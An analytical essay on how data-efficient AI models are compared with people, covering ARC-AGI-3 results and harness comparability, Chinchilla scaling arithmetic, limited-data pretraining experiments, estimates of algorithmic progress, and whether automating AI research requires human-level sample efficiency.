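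The adapter gives the better comparison with people, since the human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. It is also closer to how companies deploy their models. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because all the models use the same interface, but it partly tests whether a model writes down the right information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but not harnesses designed for the benchmark. Scores from different harnesses aren't comparable. TNW concedes that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

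Another problem is that a harness designed for the benchmark can contain strategies its designers worked out. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The researchers had probably supplied much of the strategy for the first game, which would count as a prior in Chollet's formula.

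### Finding the rules and carrying out a plan

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its average efficiency ratio against people, counted in actions, was therefore about 0.48. The leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to finish it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected even a model that could solve the games to need much more exploration than a person.

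Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, tried to separate discovering the rules from using them. They asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, collected 144 successful runs from 64 participants, and compared these with published runs by language models in special harnesses. For each hidden rule, they recorded when it first affected the game and when the player first showed they had recognised it.

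| Average number of actions | People | Models with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| From a rule's first effect to its recognition | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| From recognising all the main rules to finishing the level | 95.1 | 49.2 |

If these figures are right, the models were faster than people both at finding the rules and at using them. About 41% of people's information-seeking actions involved trying something with no particular hypothesis in mind, compared with 11% of the models'.

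The size of the difference is unreliable. Liu and colleagues told participants that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. A person may also understand a rule long before mentioning it, whereas the models wrote down their conclusions as they went. Some of the harnesses were designed with knowledge of the public games. Because the study covers only successful runs, it doesn't measure how often either group fails to work out a game.

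### Winning without understanding

An agent could in principle win by searching instead of learning the rules. The winning program in a 2025 preview competition, which scored 12.58%, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those first. The runner-up mapped the situations it had already seen. Both programs searched for a winning sequence by trial and error, but more efficiently than by choosing actions at random.

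Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, makes the much stronger claim that unintelligent routines can win all 25 public games. According to Liew, ten need only a single blind action, five need one test action first, and eight need the same action repeated 50 to 200 times. Trying varied actions or pressing one key repeatedly wins the other two.

This seems to conflict with ARC Prize's checks, in which random play lasting up to a million steps was not supposed to complete any level after the first. Liew's random player also scored zero on five of the public games. Liew reports a software fault that lets an agent skip 18 games with an invalid click, and can't confirm how one of the wins happened. Some of the wins probably resulted from software faults or covered only the easy first levels.

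Even if Liew is right, the finding applies only to the public games. ARC Prize already advises against using those games as evidence of progress, and it has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Astra's scores come from games that outside developers can't inspect. Astra also uses half as many actions as people do, which blind search doesn't explain well. In some of the public games, its notes contain the positions of objects, the rules that connect them, and plans for several moves ahead, as one would expect if it had worked out how the game operates.

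### Practice on similar games

A model that has never seen a particular task may still have trained on thousands like it. ARC Prize describes how a developer could have a model generate new tasks in the style of the benchmark, try to solve them, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts. After millions of successful attempts, a task that is new to the model may differ little from one it has already solved.

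ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. It tested Gemini 3 with a prompt that didn't mention ARC or give the colour for each number, yet the model used the correct colours in its reasoning.

Similar doubts apply to ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead over earlier models to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although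 his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. The results cover only Opus 5 and its competitors at the time, so they don't show how much practice contributed to Astra's scores.

In Chollet's terms, such practice is a prior rather than experience, so action efficiency leaves it out, along with what people learned before playing. Liu and colleagues found that people compared a game to something familiar in 26% of runs and models did so in 22% of successful runs. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from a Mario game, and one model recognised that a game resembled peg solitaire. The models recognised between 7% and 11% of rules before those rules had any effect, compared with 4% for people. The games are evidently more familiar to both groups than the designers intended.

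If developers can generate practice problems that resemble real research, a model that learns quickly because of such practice will also learn quickly when doing research. Otherwise, ARC-AGI-3 scores will overstate how fast the model would learn in research.

### Why counting actions ignores computation

Only moves that reach the game count as actions, so a model can consider a thousand sequences before choosing one without adding to its action count. This resembles the dispute over simulated practice in Atari 100k and AlphaZero, except that a language model can also write its own simulator. A third harness let Astra run code, while the human testers had neither a computer nor a notepad. Astra wrote separate programs to navigate a maze, fight guards and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game.

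Astra's cost gives a rough idea of how much computation it used. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved, so Astra was roughly 20 times as expensive. ARC Prize also estimates that a tester's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, but that isn't a fair comparison with the price of a model, which must also cover chips and profit.

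Astra sometimes cost less to run when it reasoned more per move. In the Standard harness, it cost about half as much at maximum reasoning effort as with no reasoning, and scored much higher. A likely reason is that a player who understands the game finishes sooner.

### Equal playing time in AI GameStore

AI GameStore, the set of 100 adapted games from Ying and colleagues, gives people and models two minutes of play instead of counting their actions. Each person played ten randomly chosen games once, and each model played every game three times. The game paused after each second of play while the model read a description of the game, its own notes, and recent screenshots and moves, then chose its next actions. With these pauses, two minutes of play usually took a model at least 20 minutes.

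The best model's score, 8.5% of the human median, is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. On 30 to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median, and the calculation counts those scores as 1%. If a model scored 1% on 35 games and 27% on the other 65, its geometric mean would be 1^0.35 × 27^0.65, or about 8.5%, while its ordinary average would be 18%. So the result is compatible with a model that reaches about a quarter of human performance on most games and makes no progress on the rest.

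The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that require little timing, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap. They approached human scores mainly on games that placed a high demand on only one ability. The models did badly even though they received a description of the game, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't provide.

However, all seven models date from 2025, when the leading models also scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so we can't assume that Astra would do equally badly. Testing current models on AI GameStore would help show whether the progress on ARC-AGI-3 extends to games that don't resemble it, particularly since 90 of the 100 games remain private.

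### What a new skill costs in post-training

The figures are very different when developers want a model to keep what it learns. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that each new skill requires at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. His examples include specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers who write realistic securities filings. An educated person, he notes, doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. A model also makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each textbook problem, whereas a student might do it once or twice.

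The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), helps explain the large number of attempts. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every attempt fails, none scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is about 12% (1 − 0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 0.12). If expert demonstrations first raise the model's chance to one in ten, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 57%. This is why developers often pay for demonstrations before they begin reinforcement learning.

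A pass or fail also provides at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took 15,000 tokens, and it doesn't show which step went wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks people learn at work in much the same way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks people learn more from each adjustment than models do, partly because they can work out what caused the result, and that they are better at judging their own work. He regards both as differences of degree that AI developers are already reducing.

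Patel gives no sources for his numbers. K2-Horizon's developers made at most 128 attempts each time they drew a task, but their attempts at tool use still totaled about 205,000.

The amount of data that companies buy is also a poor measure of how much a model needs. A company that sells a model to millions of people has good reason to keep buying examples long after the model is competent if they make it even slightly more reliable. Patel's evidence shows that developers use enormous amounts of expert data, but it doesn't show how well the models would perform with a hundredth as much.

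### Learning from a few examples, one problem or one book

Experiments with very small training sets suggest that a hundredth as many examples can sometimes be enough. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen question-and-answer pairs. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needed the examples mainly to learn how to present it.

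In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, and its score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same result. However, the model made many thousands of attempts at the one problem, so the training was sample-efficient only if samples are counted as problems rather than attempts.

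The model may not have learned much new mathematics either. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave random rewards to a larger model from the same family, and its score on the same test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out abilities the model already had. The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. These experiments therefore don't refute Patel, whose claim concerns skills that pretraining hasn't already supplied.

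Better evidence comes from weight updates on puzzles that are new to the model. In ARC Prize's 2024 competition, the best systems used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights for each puzzle using that puzzle's few examples. One of them scored 53.5% on the private test of the first ARC benchmark. A handful of examples can therefore be enough for useful weight updates, at least when developers have prepared the model for that type of puzzle and create more examples by altering the originals.

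*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can acquire substantial new knowledge from one document. The models had to translate Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, using a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. When translating into Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8 out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

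Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) later found that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's translated sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar, whereas a person would expect to learn from both. The models could still pick up a usable amount of a new language from a few hundred pages, far less text than they had for any language they learned in pretraining. But Gemini could translate Kalamang only while the book was in its prompt.

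## Estimating whether training has become more data-efficient

Knowing how much data a model needs to learn a new skill today is not enough to predict how much it will need in five years. If training becomes more data-efficient every year, models could eventually learn from as little data as people do, however large the gap is now. Researchers know a good deal about how a language model's error depends on its size and the amount of text it is trained on, and since 2025 they have tested how far extra computation can replace missing text. They know much less about how data efficiency has changed over time, because the rates of "algorithmic progress" that forecasters usually quote measure savings in computation rather than data.

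### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text.

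The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from a chart, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 406 | 0.3392 | 411 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 0.3478 | 2,085 | 0.3658 |

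The correction also made the constants consistent with the design of Chinchilla, the model DeepMind had built using the results. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply that about 20 is best, while the original ones implied about 70. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97, of which 0.081 comes from the network's limited size and 0.075 from the limited amount of training text.

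### How much data an infinitely large network would save

Training a model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. If the amount of computation is fixed, a developer who makes the network 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. The larger network reduces A/N^a by about a percent of its value, and the smaller corpus increases B/D^b by about b percent of its value. At the best split, these two changes cancel out:

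a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The network's part of the loss is therefore b/a times the text's part. Now suppose that the network becomes infinitely large, so its part of the loss disappears. The model can reach the same total loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, because the text's part can grow to fill the gap:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) · B/D^b

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

An infinitely large network needs 8.5 times less text with the original constants and 7.1 times less with the corrected ones. E, A and B cancel out, and the result hardly depends on the corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit to a different collection of web text in which a and b are both 0.3527, which also implies 7.1 times less text.

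The saving is limited because the formula adds the two terms. A larger network reduces only the term for network size, not the loss from too little training data.

### Whether brain size explains human efficiency

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any language model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, models might match people's data efficiency once they are 20 times larger.

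Patel answers with the calculation above, rounding the saving in data to a factor of about ten. A network 20 times larger would shrink the part of the loss that depends on network size to 20^(−a) of its previous value, or about a third. This would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.1 with the corrected constants, or 4.5 with the original ones. Even if each synapse were worth thousands of parameters, the factor could not exceed 7 or 8.5, respectively. An infinitely large network would still need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, or some 700 times as many words as Patel's adult has heard.

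However, the calculation assumes that the smaller model uses the best split between size and text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than that, some on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Most of the avoidable loss in a model trained this way comes from its size, so a larger network would save much more text. With a and b both equal to 0.3527, an infinitely large network would need about 1/170 as much text to reach the same loss.

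By Patel's figures, a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens is close to the best split between parameters and data, so the smaller saving applies to it. Neither saving is close to a factor of a million, but the gap for a single ability may be much smaller than that. The earlier estimate for in-context learning started at a factor of 30, and a 7-fold saving would close a large part of a 30-fold gap.

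### The limits of the formula

The most obvious objection to this argument is that it extrapolates the formula far beyond the models used to fit it. Those models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, so a network with 100 trillion would be about 6,000 times as large as the largest. If it read only 200 million words, it would have nearly 400,000 parameters for every token. Besiroglu and colleagues left five models out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. These models had the least text for their size, fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and did even worse than the formula predicts. Some had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar amounts of computation.

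*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the formula's method for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions of loss get worse as models use more compute than those it was fitted to.

A deeper objection is that the constants describe one way of training. DeepMind's models used conventional settings and never ran out of fresh text. A different method could change B or b. Halving B, for example, would reduce the text a model needs by a factor of 2^(1/0.3658), or 6.7, almost as much as an infinitely large network would save. The calculation therefore shows that size alone would not close the gap under ordinary training, but not whether a large network could close it if developers trained it differently.

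### Fixed text and unlimited computation

One way to look for such a method is to fix the amount of text and let researchers use as much computation as they like. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* with 200 million tokens of web text, roughly as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. They wanted to prepare for a shortage of text, because the estimates they cite suggest that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining computation grows fourfold.

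Kim and colleagues found that the usual response to a shortage of training text, training a larger network on repeated passes through the same text, soon stops working because of overfitting. The model memorises details of its training text that don't help with new text, and its loss on new text begins to rise. Making the network ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

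Weight decay counteracts this by repeatedly shrinking the weights towards zero during training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise details. Developers usually set it to 0.1. For their largest models, Kim and colleagues got the best results with a value about 30 times higher. The loss then fell steadily as the network grew, following the formula

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. This allows a more direct test of the brain-size explanation, because it concerns a small corpus and many passes. According to the formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the loss that an infinitely large one would reach. Unless the trend changes at some larger size, expanding the network to the size of a brain would achieve almost nothing.

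### Ensembles and distillation

Several networks can learn more from the same text than one large network can. In an ensemble, researchers train each network from a different random starting point, with the text in a different order, and average the networks' predictions. Kim and colleagues suggest that this works because a single network tends to rely on one of several useful clues, while separate networks use different ones. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks did better than the projected limit for a single network of any size.

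To express these gains as data efficiency, Kim and colleagues measured how the standard method's loss falls with more training text. They then worked out how much text the standard method would need to match each new method.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Largest version trained | Projected limit |
|---|---|---|
| One network with strong weight decay | 2.09 times less data | 2.29 times less data |
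| Ensemble with strong weight decay | 3.75 times less data | 5.17 times less data |

The first column is more reliable because the second extrapolates from networks with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely large ones and, for the ensembles, to infinitely many of them. Even at the projected limit, the system would only match a standard one trained on about a billion tokens, which is very little by current standards.

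These savings in data required far more computation. The largest ensemble had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model trained on the text 16 times, as the paper's rule of thumb implies, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The Chinchilla rule would pair 200 million tokens with a network of 10 million parameters, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations to train. The ensemble therefore used roughly 10,000 times as much computation on the same text.

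An ensemble also takes more compute to run than a single model, but distillation can reduce this. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write synthetic text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. More surprisingly, a model trained on text from another model of the same size did much better than its teacher. All the information in this synthetic text came from the same 200 million tokens, so the gain must have come from using them more thoroughly.

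It is unclear whether these gains would hold at a larger scale. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving stays about the same as the corpus grows. But DeepSeek-V4's corpus is about 20,000 times the size of their largest, and they fitted each curve to only four corpus sizes.

### How a badly tuned baseline exaggerates the gains

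Kim and colleagues also report a much larger, 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency from a different experiment, in which they further trained a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens.

Part of this saving reflects a weak baseline. Updating the single model's weights after smaller batches of text was enough on its own to raise its average from 30.6% to 34.5% when it was trained on the 4 billion tokens. The model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings, so it might also have improved with better ones. The count also excludes all the text the models were trained on before the experiment.

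*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case, in which diffusion language models seemed to learn more from a small corpus mostly because the ordinary models had poor settings. Diffusion models learn by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. With 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for an ordinary model of the same size. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42.

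Xu and colleagues then applied the idea of hiding words to ordinary models, training each one on the original text and on copies with random words missing. This discourages the model from relying on memorised details. Even with strong weight decay, it improved the loss by as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text would have.

They also found a flaw in the Chinchilla formula. It adds separate terms for network size and amount of text, which implies that extra text reduces the loss by the same amount in a network of any size. In their experiments, a shortage of text raised the loss more in larger networks, so extra size helps less when text is scarce. If this holds for much larger networks, the savings of 7 or 8.5 times overstate how much brain size explains.

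### What repeated and paraphrased text is worth

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a model gains from rereading text or from reading paraphrases of it. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, and extended the Chinchilla formula to

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

This time D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of each relative to a fresh token. An η of 1 means it is as useful as a fresh token, and 0 means it is worthless.

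The first repetitions help nearly as much as fresh text, but the total gain levels off. The table shows the limits that the fitted constants imply at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, as multiples of the original corpus.

| Parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 0.6 | close to 0 |

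For the model with 600 million parameters, three extra passes through the corpus are worth about 2.1 corpora of fresh text. For a model the size of Chinchilla, even unlimited extra passes would be worth only about 0.6 of a corpus.

The last row is uncertain because it applies the fit to a network more than 100 times as large as any in the experiment. Still, it differs from the result of Kim and colleagues, whose curves suggest a constant saving. Kim and colleagues tested ensembles, and networks with far more parameters than tokens, while Qin and colleagues tested only repetition and paraphrasing. Frontier models are trained under conditions closer to those in the table, so I would not assume that a fivefold saving applies to them.

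The paraphrases also came from an outside model that had been trained on a much larger corpus. That model could have added information missing from the original text, so a gain from paraphrasing is not purely a gain in data efficiency. The same problem arose with the synthetic stories and articles in the BabyLM entry GPT-BERT. Generating the text with a model trained only on the fixed corpus avoids this problem.

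### Very large networks on small corpora

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes a more radical change. He suggests training a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of very diverse text. The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, would repeatedly rise to a very high value and then fall.

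The idea draws on grokking. A small network that practises arithmetic may first memorise its examples and fail on all new ones. If training continues long enough, it sometimes finds a general method and starts to solve new problems too. Gwern hypothesises that large updates could "catapult" a very large network out of solutions based on memorising and towards simpler ones that generalise. Such a network would remember little of what it read and perform badly until late in training. Gwern thinks this could explain why people learn well from little data despite forgetting so much.

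Nobody has tested this at the proposed scale, and Gwern calls it speculative. He suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would look for a training schedule that makes a model improve faster on the hardest problems as it grows, then inspect the network to see whether it had learned a real method of calculation.

The existing evidence is mixed. Gwern cites Kim and colleagues and NanoGPT Slowrun, a competition in training with limited data, as recent work that also favours more parameters, strong regularisation and many passes. But the curve Kim and colleagues fitted predicts that a single network would gain little from growing beyond 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they trained. In their experiments, several small networks also did better than one large one. Gwern could reply that they did not use his learning-rate schedule. A failed test would also be hard to interpret, since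 he expects poor results until late in training.

The computation would be feasible. Training a network with 100 trillion parameters on 100 million words takes about 8 × 10²² operations per pass, so seven passes would take about as many operations as training Chinchilla. A thousand passes would be a very large training run, and fitting the network into memory would be difficult regardless of the number of passes.

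### Saving computation without saving data

None of these experiments shows how quickly data efficiency has improved in practice. Forecasters often use estimates of algorithmic progress instead. *AI software progress*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, uses "algorithmic progress" to mean improvements that let models reach the same capabilities with less computation, and counts better data among the causes.

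Chinchilla, one of the best-known advances in compute efficiency, made training less data-efficient. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the corrected formula, a model with the best split between parameters and tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with 47 billion parameters and about 890 billion tokens, which is half the computation but three times the data.

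| Change | Computation for the same performance | Data for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher's split to Chinchilla's | Less | More |
| Dense network to sparse network | Less | About the same |
| Ordinary text to carefully chosen text | Less | Less |
| One network to an ensemble, with fixed text | Usually much more | Less |

Only the last of these changes helps a model learn more from the same text. Choosing better text also reduces the number of tokens a model needs, but it may not make the model better at learning. For example, if only one page in ten of a corpus is useful for a test, a developer who removes the other nine could reach the same score with a tenth of the tokens and the same training program.

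The terminology adds to the confusion. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "data efficiency" for methods of selecting and pruning training examples. These methods are useful, but they mostly improve the training data rather than the model's ability to learn from it.

### Byrnes's breakdown of algorithmic progress

According to one widely quoted estimate from Epoch, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Steven Byrnes disputes both figures in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he divides the progress since 2018 into five parts:

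- Improvements to the learning algorithm itself come to less than a factor of ten after the introduction of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and the Chinchilla correction. That is about 30% a year.
- Methods that allow longer context windows are probably very important, but Byrnes does not know how to quantify them.
- Better use of particular hardware can save a lot, but only up to a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than fully occupied.
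- Better data includes work by paid experts and text written by stronger models. Byrnes is confident that it matters, but not of how much.
- Some changes, such as training models to reason at length or use tools, add abilities rather than efficiency.

Byrnes objects that Epoch's estimate counts old inventions again as models grow. If the transformer's advantage were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, Epoch's method would show a tenfold improvement over those years even with no change to the algorithm. Amodei's figure of a fourfold improvement each year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that the figure counts some improvements in hardware and computing power as algorithmic.

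Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small program that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could come from multiplying a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisation and 8 for better data. On these numbers, better data contributed more than better learning algorithms.

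However, Byrnes chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total, rather than measuring them separately. He also says he has no experience training language models. Someone could measure the contribution of data by training nanochat on the type of text used for GPT-2 and seeing how much worse it did. Even if Byrnes's factor of 5 for algorithms is right, it is a saving in computation, and we could not tell from it how many tokens the improved algorithms saved.

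### Patel's claim of little progress

Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient, and cites as evidence a report by Epoch that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't collect its training methods that way. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if secret methods accounted for most of the progress.

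The speed at which competitors catch up is weaker evidence than it seems about whether progress came from data or from methods. A better learning algorithm produces a model that gives better answers, and competitors can train on those answers without knowing the algorithm. They would therefore catch up quickly even if the progress came from methods. Methods also spread directly, because researchers publish many of them and move between companies.

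Patel could still be right, because Byrnes's breakdown is compatible with his view and developers with plenty of text have little reason to use thousands of times more computation to save some of it. But if they haven't tried hard to save data, slow progress in the past is only weak evidence that progress will be slow once data become scarce. The experiments with fixed text suggest that developers could save at least some data, mostly with techniques that researchers have known for years.

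### What a valid series of measurements would need

Nobody appears to have published a series that tracks the data efficiency of language model training over many years. Dorner compiled a similar series for programs that learn games and robot control. The BabyLM competition has limited models to the same amounts of text since 2023, but it has changed its tests and rules, so its winning scores don't form a consistent series.

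Researchers could build such a series by taking the standard training methods of, say, 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, and measuring how much text from the same collection each needs to reach the same loss on new text from the same source. The training and test collections would have to stay fixed, and no method could use the output of a model trained on any other data. The loss should be per character rather than per token, because tokenizers have changed. Every method would also need equally careful tuning, to avoid the mistake that made diffusion models look better than they were.

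The researchers would also have to control for computation. If newer methods could use more of it, the series would reflect increased computation as well as better learning. The researchers could give every method the same amount, or estimate the best result each could achieve with unlimited computation. Both measurements would be useful, but for different questions. The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison with several amounts of text, since a method that does better on 200 million tokens may do worse on 200 billion.

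Deciding which techniques to credit to each year is harder. Weight decay and ensembles are much older than current language models. If researchers retuned the 2019 method with strong weight decay, some of the apparent progress since then would disappear. Researchers could measure changes in practice by comparing the methods developers used each year, or changes in knowledge by comparing the best use of the techniques available each year.

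Even a good series of this kind would cover only pretraining. Patel's complaint about needing hundreds of experts for each new skill concerns post-training. To measure data efficiency there, researchers would also have to hold the starting model constant and count the demonstrations, tasks and attempts it needs to learn a new skill.

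## Judging whether automated AI research requires human-level sample efficiency

Nobody has measured how fast data efficiency is improving, so nobody can say when models will learn from as little data as people do. This makes the automation of AI research very hard to forecast if it requires human-level sample efficiency, but matters much less if models that need more data than people can do the work. Dwarkesh Patel left open which is true in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026, but has since concluded that such models will probably be good enough. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, though people still direct it. In one public test, AI agents fell behind people after at most a few thousand dollars of work.

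### Why research might need a fast learner

Researchers mostly work on problems that nobody has solved, so a model has few examples to learn from. Research judgement is also poorly recorded, because a published paper describes the experiment that worked but rarely the ideas the researcher rejected or why. Forethought notes that skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly to new tasks. If that continues, developers may have to create data for most parts of the research workflow by recording researchers' screens or building many separate practice environments.

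Building training environments is slow. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the training-data company Mechanize, where one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single failure in a frontier model. Whether this delay would hold back automation depends on how often research requires new skills. Suppose it currently involves 5,000 skills that models lack. At that rate, a company with 500 engineers could cover them all in ten weeks. But if research created 500 new skills a week, the engineers would never reduce the backlog, and the company would need a model that could learn skills by itself.

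Some parts of AI research also have to be learned from very few examples. A company trains only a few frontier models a year, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that testing whether it does can take millions of dollars of computation. No developer can therefore give a model thousands of examples of such decisions and their results.

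Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that AI research is too messy to automate by optimising a score. For example, his team found that a small set of synthetic instructions also improved a model's mathematics and reasoning, which nobody had been aiming for. He expects AI systems to be good at rapid trial and error on narrow measures such as the loss, but he doesn't think people make decisions like training the first GPT-3 that way.

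In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. The spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can earn money from a skill this year even if it expects to have models that learn better next year.

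### Why a slow learner might be enough

Patel's June essay also gives the main opposing argument. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, since they would be old by the end and could work on only one project at a time. A model has to learn a skill only once, and every copy then has it. If teaching a skill costs $10 million and the copies use it a billion times, the training costs one cent per use. For a specialised research skill used only 100,000 times, it would cost $100 per use, still less than an hour of a well-paid engineer's time.

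Much of AI research may also be ordinary work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) assumes that it consists largely of optimising software, testing experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. Models have plenty of examples of software engineering to learn from, and a computer can check many of the results.

An AI company also has the advantage of automating its own workplace. As Forethought points out, staff can watch a model fail at a research task and find out why. They can then have models think for a long time to produce good demonstrations, write tests and build a practice environment. A model that learns slowly can get a great deal of practice if the company can generate it.

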